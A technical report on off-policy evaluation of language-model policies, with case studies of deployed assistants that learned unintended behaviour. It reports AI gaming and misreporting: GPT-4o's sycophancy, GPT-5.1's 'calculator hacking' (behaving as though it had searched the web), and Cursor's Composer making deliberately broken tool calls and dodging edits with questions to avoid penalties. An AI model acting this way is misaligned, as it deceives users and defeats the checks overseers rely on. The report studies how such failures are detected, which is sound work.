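The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predicted rewards or the logging probabilities are right. Dudík and colleagues prove that its bias depends on the product of the two errors. For example, if the predicted rewards are too high by 0.1 everywhere and the probabilities are off by 10%, the bias is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the direct method.

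They tested the method on nine public classification datasets with 4 to 26 possible labels. For each example, they revealed whether one randomly chosen label was correct, hid the rest, and estimated a classifier's error rate from this partial information. They repeated this 500 times. The direct method had a large bias because its simple reward model fitted poorly. Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation had almost no bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

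But each label had at least a 1 in 26 chance of selection, so no weight exceeded 26. When an exploit is rare, an inaccurate reward model can make the doubly robust estimate much worse than plain importance weighting. With the toy assistant's faulty reward model, the estimate starts at 3.5. Each exploit in the log lowers it by 3, because the model predicted 6, the true reward was 0 and the weight is 500 out of 1,000 answers. Logs with zero, one and two exploits therefore give 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5. The estimate is correct on average, but it doesn't protect against the exploit, because it has a 37% chance of being 3.5 for a policy worth 0.5. Its variance depends on the reward model's errors on rare answers, and those are the errors that training exploits.

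### Effective sample size

An analyst can use the weights to estimate how much information a log contains about a new policy. The effective sample size is roughly the number of answers drawn directly from the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{log}})}$$

The approximation holds because the weights average 1 in a large log and their variance is the chi-squared divergence. For the policy that gives exploits half the time, the divergence is about 250, so 1,000 logged answers give an effective sample size of about 4. An effective sample size of 1,000 would require about 250,000 logged answers.

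The same calculation for the KL-penalised toy policies shows how quickly the information runs out:

| β | Exploits | Chi-squared | Effective sample from 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.25 | 800 |
| 1 | 17.8% | 31.7 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 949 | 1 |

We can evaluate the mildly optimised policy well from the log, but we can learn almost nothing about the collapsed one. A good policy that has learned correct answers that are rare in the log would be just as hard to evaluate.

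Logged data are much better at measuring bad behaviour that was already common, and the alarm based on unusual answers hardly detects such behaviour. In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, ordinary PPO raised the sycophancy rate from about a third to two-thirds. If nothing else about the answers had changed, chi-squared would be only 0.5, and 1,000 logged answers would give about as precise an estimate as 667 answers from the new policy.

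The effective sample size can be misleadingly high when coverage is missing. In a log of 500 good answers and no exploits, every answer has the same weight, so the effective sample size comes out as 500. The problem shows in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

Engineers working with a language model can often avoid the difficulty by generating new answers and reading them. A sample of ten answers from the toy policy would contain at least one exploit 99.9% of the time. Logged data are more useful for outcomes that engineers can observe only in real use, such as whether an answer solved the user's problem.

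The toy example shows three separate ways in which logged data can fail to reveal over-optimisation:

| Problem | What the analyst sees | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains no exploits | Exploit rate of 0%; self-normalised true reward of 1.00 | Average weight of 0.5 |
| A cap of 10 removes most of the exploits' weight | Exploit rate of 1%; self-normalised true reward of 0.98 | Average capped weight of 0.51 |
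| The log records only the proxy reward | A sevenfold gain, from 0.51 to 3.5 | None in the weights |

When the log records only the proxy reward, the estimate is correct on average for the proxy but does not measure the true reward. More data would make the estimate more precise, but fixing this requires someone to grade the answers or record an outcome closer to the true reward.

### A confidence bound as a release gate

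An operator could require high confidence, based on logged data, that a new policy beats the current one before releasing it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops a lower bound on the new policy's expected total reward for this purpose. The method scales each run's total reward to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the run's importance weight.

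Weighted rewards can in principle be enormous, and standard bounds have to allow for the largest possible value. In a simulated 20-step task in which a car must climb out of a valley, some actions were up to about three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. If that ratio occurred at every step, the weight would exceed a billion. In 100,000 runs, the largest weighted reward was only about 316 and the average was 0.191. The table compares lower bounds that should hold with 95% confidence.

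| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

A reward that cannot fall below 0 makes the negative bounds useless. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by capping each weighted reward Xᵢ at a threshold c. Capping can only lower an average, so any lower bound on the capped average also holds for the original. With a failure probability of δ, Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c) and s² for the sample variance of the capped values, the bound is

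$$V \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

A high cap increases the two terms being subtracted, while a low cap removes too much of the reward. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap c and the rest to calculate the bound. The best cap in the car task was around 100.

This kind of cap is safe for a lower bound on a benefit but would be unsafe for estimating a harm, because it also lowers the estimated exploit rate. A gate on harm needs an upper bound, such as the one Bottou and colleagues obtain by adding back the missing coverage.

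The gate's reliability also depends on which reward the log records. With 1,000 answers from the toy assistant graded for true reward, the bound is typically about 0.45, below the current policy's 0.4995, so the gate blocks the release. If the log records the proxy reward instead, the bound is also about 0.45, and the gate blocks the policy only because there is too little evidence. With a million logged answers, the bound on the proxy reward rises to about 3.2, and the gate approves a policy that gives exploits half the time. With true rewards, the bound would be 0.4986 and the gate would still block the release.

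### Long sequences of actions

When a policy takes many actions, the weight for the whole sequence is the product of the weights for each action. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies is 0.01 at every token. Over the whole answer, 1 + χ² is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so 1,000 logged answers have an effective sample size of about 7.

Multiplying fewer weights reduces this variance but ignores some effects. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that uses only the weight of the current recommendation. This ignores later actions and any difference in how often the two policies bring users to a given situation, but the resulting bias is small if the policies are similar. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step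 Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the weights over several steps of a session, partly because that difference in frequency cannot be computed directly in practice.

Single-step weights, like penalties on actions, don't account for how a policy changes the states it reaches. In the insulin task, an estimate that reweights each dose but keeps the logged glucose levels would miss most of the harm.

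### Causes missing from the log

The method also assumes that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of answer and the outcome. Suppose a support service gives short or detailed answers. Half its questions are easy and half are hard, but the log doesn't record which. Users solve their problem after 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, whichever kind of answer they get. Staff give detailed answers to 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones.

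In the log, short answers succeed 78% of the time and detailed ones 42%. An analyst who knew only that each kind makes up half of the log would predict 78% success for a policy that always gives short answers, but the actual rate would be 60%. Collecting more data would not reduce the error, and the weights would look normal, since they are all 0 or 2.

Random choice solves this problem because, as Bottou and colleagues explain, no hidden cause can influence both the treatment and the outcome when chance alone determines the treatment. Language models usually sample their answers at random, which helps. But the log has to contain everything the model saw, including hidden instructions and earlier messages, or the recorded probabilities will be wrong.

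People may also change their behaviour in response to the new policy. When Bottou and colleagues estimated the effect of raising or lowering the score an ad needs for a prominent position, they explicitly excluded reactions by users and advertisers. We might learn from a log of ratings for single answers that users like flattery, but not whether they would stop trusting an assistant that always flattered them.

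### Offline estimates and live results

The strongest test of off-policy evaluation would be to predict a new policy's effect from logs and then check the prediction with an A/B test. The work discussed here offers less direct evidence. Dudík and colleagues compared estimates with a known answer, but on converted classification datasets. Thomas and colleagues tested their digital marketing method in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) provides a shared test-bed, using a dataset that staff at the advertising company Criteo helped create.

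The YouTube experiments are live, but they test importance weights as part of training. The recommender learns from logs produced by several earlier systems, some of which its developers did not control. Without correction, it tends to copy whatever those systems showed most. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the logging policy shows the worst item most often and the best item least often. A policy trained on these logs without correction favours the middle items and shows the best one only 4.5% of the time, while one trained with importance weights learns to show the best item every time.

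On YouTube itself, the developers did not know the logging probabilities, so they trained a second output layer to estimate them. They also capped the weights at about 20. The table shows the results of the live tests.

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration for 5% of users, with the data used in training | +0.07% | – |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
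| Weights adapted to showing several videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Cap raised from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | – |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved system became the control for the next test, so the gains cannot be added together.

Importance weights nearly tripled the share of recommended videos from outside the most frequently recommended group, but viewing time did not change significantly. The number of videos viewed rose, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that people enjoyed the service more. But spending the same time on more videos could also mean that people abandoned more of them. In the next test, viewing time and the number of videos viewed moved in opposite directions, so even a perfect offline prediction of one would have been a poor guide to the other.

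The result for the cap shows why theory alone cannot set it. A higher cap has less bias, but it reduced viewing time, possibly because the policy overfitted to a few logged recommendations that happened to do well. Chen and colleagues do not report offline predictions for these tests, so we can't tell whether the results could have been predicted from logs. The effects are also small. If the standard deviation of viewing time equalled its mean, detecting a change of 0.85% would take an effective sample of about 55,000, and any bias from capping would have to be well below 1%.

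### Correcting the reward model

Importance weights can also help to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), the researchers retrain the reward model on the original human comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

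$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

This requires no new answers or labels. It should help when the reward model is too simple to fit human preferences everywhere, because the weights prioritise accuracy on the answers the current policy tends to give. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the retrained model becomes the best available one for the current policy. With limited data, their bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

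In practice, they train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model and repeat. They also reset the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy each round. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model provides the preferences and is used to evaluate the results. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

| Task and model | Starting policy | Ordinary training | Corrected, three rounds |
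|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Most of these results come from a single run, but the improvement is consistent. It also appeared when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model, with a rise from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining added less than two hours to a nine-hour run.

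It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Resetting the KL reference, as described earlier, while keeping the original reward model achieved about two-thirds of that gain, with a win rate of 67.5%.

The weights in these experiments were also very weak. Raw weights vary too much to use directly, so Ackermann and colleagues limited them and then raised them to the power of 0.001. No pair could then count even 1% more than in ordinary training, although pairs that had become extremely unlikely could count noticeably less. Other powers, up to 0.03, also beat PPO, but the stronger weights gave no clear further benefit. The reported comparisons don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so part of the remaining gain may come from using a newly trained reward model with slightly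 different faults. The best evidence for the weights themselves is a small two-dimensional example, where the researchers used them at full strength and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

The method requires the original policy's probability for every answer in the training data, which may be unavailable if the comparisons come from several models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO. The paper reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation dataset.

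Reweighting also cannot supply comparisons that nobody made. The toy policy gives only good answers and exploits, so the relevant comparisons are between a good answer and an exploit. A set of 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy would contain one such pair on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If it contained none, people would have to compare new answers before the reward model could learn about the exploit.

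## What happened when such checks ran on products in use?

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, have published accounts of live products that picked up behaviour nobody meant to reward. In most of these cases, the standard checks did not flag the behaviour. Where the companies explain how they found the problem, they cite user complaints, employees' impressions, or a count of one particular behaviour. An independent audit of Twitter helps explain why a product can do well in tests on real users and still not give them what they say they want.

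### A/B tests and holdout groups

An A/B test gives a random group of users the new policy while another group keeps the old one, then compares the results. This avoids the main statistical problems of logged data, because the new policy produces its own answers and users are assigned at random. The difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's effect on whatever the operator records. A larger test makes that estimate more precise, but if the operator records only a proxy for its goal, the test still measures only the effect on the proxy.

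Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the flattering answers they rate and 50% of the frank ones. An update raises the share of flattering answers from 30% to 60%, so the thumbs-up rate rises from 53% to 56%. With 10,000 rated answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the updated version clearly scores higher. If thumbs-up ratings were also part of the update's reward, the result shows that training raised them but is weak evidence that the answers improved.

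Many A/B tests are also too short to detect slow effects, such as users gradually losing trust in an assistant. To detect these, operators can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old policy for months after everyone else has changed. A holdout also gives a fixed point of comparison for a product that changes often. But like a short test, it can reveal only effects on things the operator measures.

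### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, weighted differently, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

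An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by 1 − 3w. At w = 0.2, it leads by 0.4. Two proposed changes each raise w by 0.1. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.1, but with both it trails by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery.

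OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations covered subjects such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- Experienced model designers tried the model by hand, in what staff call "vibe checks".
- A small A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

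The A/B test therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy.

The offline results were generally good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than these impressions and launched the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the update was one of several candidates and was called HH internally. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to praise users and prolong conversations.

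The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion was separate from the formal tests. If the employees are right, though, the failure had more to do with how OpenAI weighed the warning than with whether it detected the problem.

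OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider inviting some users to test models earlier, and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A long-running holdout group would be one way to measure that satisfaction.

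However, the rollback restored a baseline with the same fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company returned to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A comparison between HH and GG would have measured only the additional flattery. The three-day response time therefore applies only to the worst version. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

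Later evidence suggests improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also cites researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, who found that GPT-5.2 performed substantially better than GPT-4o on safety. But the commercial pressure behind the original metrics has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and gave them a link to goals that included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

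### The goblin habit

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one reward used to train ChatGPT encouraged a playful style for users who selected the "Nerdy" personality. The reward also gave particularly high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which no one had intended.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. The problem had not shown up as a failing evaluation or an unusual training metric. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include creature words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

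ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences in subject matter, although the creature outputs may also have been more playful in other ways. The percentage shows how widespread the preference was but does not measure its strength.

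The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that later training can reinforce a habit like this when engineers reuse a model's outputs as examples to imitate. It found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4.

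A general measure of drift would have been a poor way to find this. If 1 in 10,000 responses originally mentioned a goblin, a 175% rise would bring that to 2.75 in 10,000. That change alone would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.0001 nats and a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.0003.

Counting words is far more sensitive. In a million responses from each version, mentions of goblins would rise from about 100 to 275, a difference of nine standard errors. That would stand out even among 50,000 words compared this way. An automatic comparison of word frequencies between versions could have detected the increase early, but it would also have flagged many harmless changes, and someone would still have had to decide which ones mattered.

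OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first investigation. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so engineers added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

This was probably not reward hacking in the strict sense used here, because nothing suggests that the goblins made ChatGPT worse overall than an earlier version. The goblins were easy to trace because the words for them are unusual. A slight tendency to overstate confidence could spread in the same way but would be much harder to count.

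### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 also developed a more clearly deceptive habit, which OpenAI's researchers called calculator hacking. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, that attributes the habit to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

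OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with this behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later tested whether a different kind of check would have caught it. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations between users and the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
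3. Use an automatic auditor to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI graders to measure how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Like off-policy evaluation, this method uses logs from an earlier policy. But it takes only the conversation before each reply and generates a new reply, so it can find outputs the earlier policy never produced.

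Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. They then finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data on its actual use. The table shows four of the 20 kinds of behaviour they tracked, in cases per 100,000 replies.

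| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. The forecast also missed the rise in emotional reliance, which is closely related to the concerns about GPT-4o.

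Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Engineers can probably fix these differences more easily than they can predict changes in what users ask.

Across several releases, when a rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method did not clearly beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same.

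The study also shows why comparing a product before and after a release can be misleading. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the model's instructions. Running a control group at the same time avoids this problem because the same events affect both groups.

In its safety report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI added calculator hacking to its deception tests. This made the behaviour easier to monitor but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4 still did it in March 2026, about four months after the release of GPT-5.1, and did it more often than GPT-5.2.

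### Composer's training on live users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with users. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if they show no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

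The short cycle keeps the data close to what the current policy would produce. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. He declined to describe the model's reward signal in more detail.

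In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, a measure of whether the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two measures resemble the user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they may not be independent evidence that the reward is right.

During this training, Composer learned two exploits. One involved tool calls, the commands a coding agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

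Suppose the reward is 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a broken call. If Composer completes a task 10% of the time, an honest attempt averages −0.8, so a broken call is better. At 90%, an honest attempt averages 0.8, and a broken call is worse. Broken calls can become more common even if training never rewards them, because training lowers the probability of honest failures and some of that probability can shift to outputs that training never discourages.

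Discarding flagged answers helped in some of the monitoring experiments described earlier, but here Composer could influence which examples the system discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success would earn on average.

The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

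A measure of successful edits can improve while this happens. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones. If Composer attempts them all, 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones stay in the code.

| Hard requests answered with a question | Edits made | Edits that stay | Share that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Half | 80 | 62 | 77.5% |
| All | 60 | 54 | 90% |

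The share of edits that stay rises from 70% to 90%, but users get 16 fewer useful edits. An engineer could see the change immediately in the number of edits made, but would have to read some of the conversations to judge whether the questions were justified.

Jackson and colleagues do not report how long either exploit lasted, how many users it affected, or how Cursor found the broken tool calls. Frequent releases also create a risk of gradual decline. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship about 34 versions in a week. If each made one aspect of the product 0.1% worse, a comparison with the previous version would probably not detect it, but the decline would total about 3% after a week and 13% after a month. PPO's update clipping has the same weakness, because it also measures change from a starting point that moves as training proceeds. A holdout group of users who kept an old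 version could reveal the decline, but neither Cursor nor OpenAI mentions one in these accounts.

### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

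Some evidence supports this view. Programmers can often tell quickly whether code works, and Composer usually receives a user's reaction within an hour. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano also said that the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks to earn more reward there. Training on real work removes this difference between training and use. The public also exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy after OpenAI's own checks had failed to stop the launch.

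But the argument fits neither of Composer's exploits well. Users may have disliked the broken tool calls, but their reactions never affected the reward because Cursor discarded those examples. A clarifying question can seem reasonable to the person who receives it, so the pattern becomes clear only in the editing rate across many conversations.

In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings were part of the cause. A person who clicks thumbs-up judges one answer, perhaps just after reading a compliment, while people who complained publicly could compare many answers and discuss them with others. Their complaints were useful partly because the reward didn't include them. If engineers turn every reaction into a training signal, they lose some of that independent evidence.

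Jackson and colleagues also reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is correct, but reward hacking arises when the reward does not capture what users want, so their argument assumes that the problem is absent.

Monitoring can also catch hacks in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial training tasks, such as rebuilding a feature that an agent has deleted from a program. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools, without relying on complaints from users, who might even have welcomed the same behaviour on a real job.

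Mistakes also do less harm in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer's training, pointed out in the Sequoia Capital interview that a failed simulation wastes only computing time, while a failure in live training reaches a user.

Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing for failures that users quickly notice and dislike. It is much weaker for behaviour that pleases people in the moment. A programmer can test code by running it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether their business idea is good has no equivalent test.

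### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

Outsiders compared the products of Twitter, now X, using a different measure from the company's own. Twitter's default feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replying, sharing or lingering. The company's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with this feed than with a reverse-chronological one.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

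The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |

The overall preference for the ranked feed was very small. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be only about 45%. These preferences were not apparent from the time people spent on the service.

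People's stated preferences are also an imperfect measure. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, mainly because it removed tweets from the person's political opponents and attacks on the person's own side. The proportion of tweets attacking the opponents stayed about the same. Replacing engagement with stated preferences would reduce hostility in the feed but might also reduce people's exposure to opposing views.

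The study covered only one short period, and its participants were younger and more likely to support the Democratic Party than Twitter users in a national survey. As with GG, the product under test had already affected the chronological baseline, because the ranking algorithm influences which accounts people discover and follow, and those accounts then fill the chronological feed.

### The cases compared

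Most of this evidence comes only from companies' own accounts. The exceptions are the New York Times reporting and later outside tests of ChatGPT, and the Twitter audit. Companies can describe only the problems they have found, and they choose which to publish, so these cases show how checks can fail but not how often.

| Case | Reward | What the checks showed | What found the problem | Time | Repair |
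|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Several signals, with user ratings added | Good offline and A/B results; some testers uneasy | Users' complaints and early monitoring | Rollback began three days after full release | Earlier version restored; sycophancy tests added |
| Goblins | Score for a playful personality | No failing evaluation | Users and employees, then word counts | About four months from first investigation to retiring the personality | Reward removed; training data filtered |
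| Calculator hacking | Reportedly a bug that rewarded superficial web use | Not stated for the original launch | Not stated; a later audit would have caught it | Still present after about four months | Added to deception tests |
| Composer: broken tool calls | Users' reactions, with invalid calls discarded | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Broken calls counted as failures |
| Composer: clarifying questions | Partly based on edits | Falling edit rate | Monitoring | Not stated | Reward changed |
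| Twitter | Predicted engagement | More time spent in A/B tests | Outside survey of users | Not applicable | None tested on the live service |
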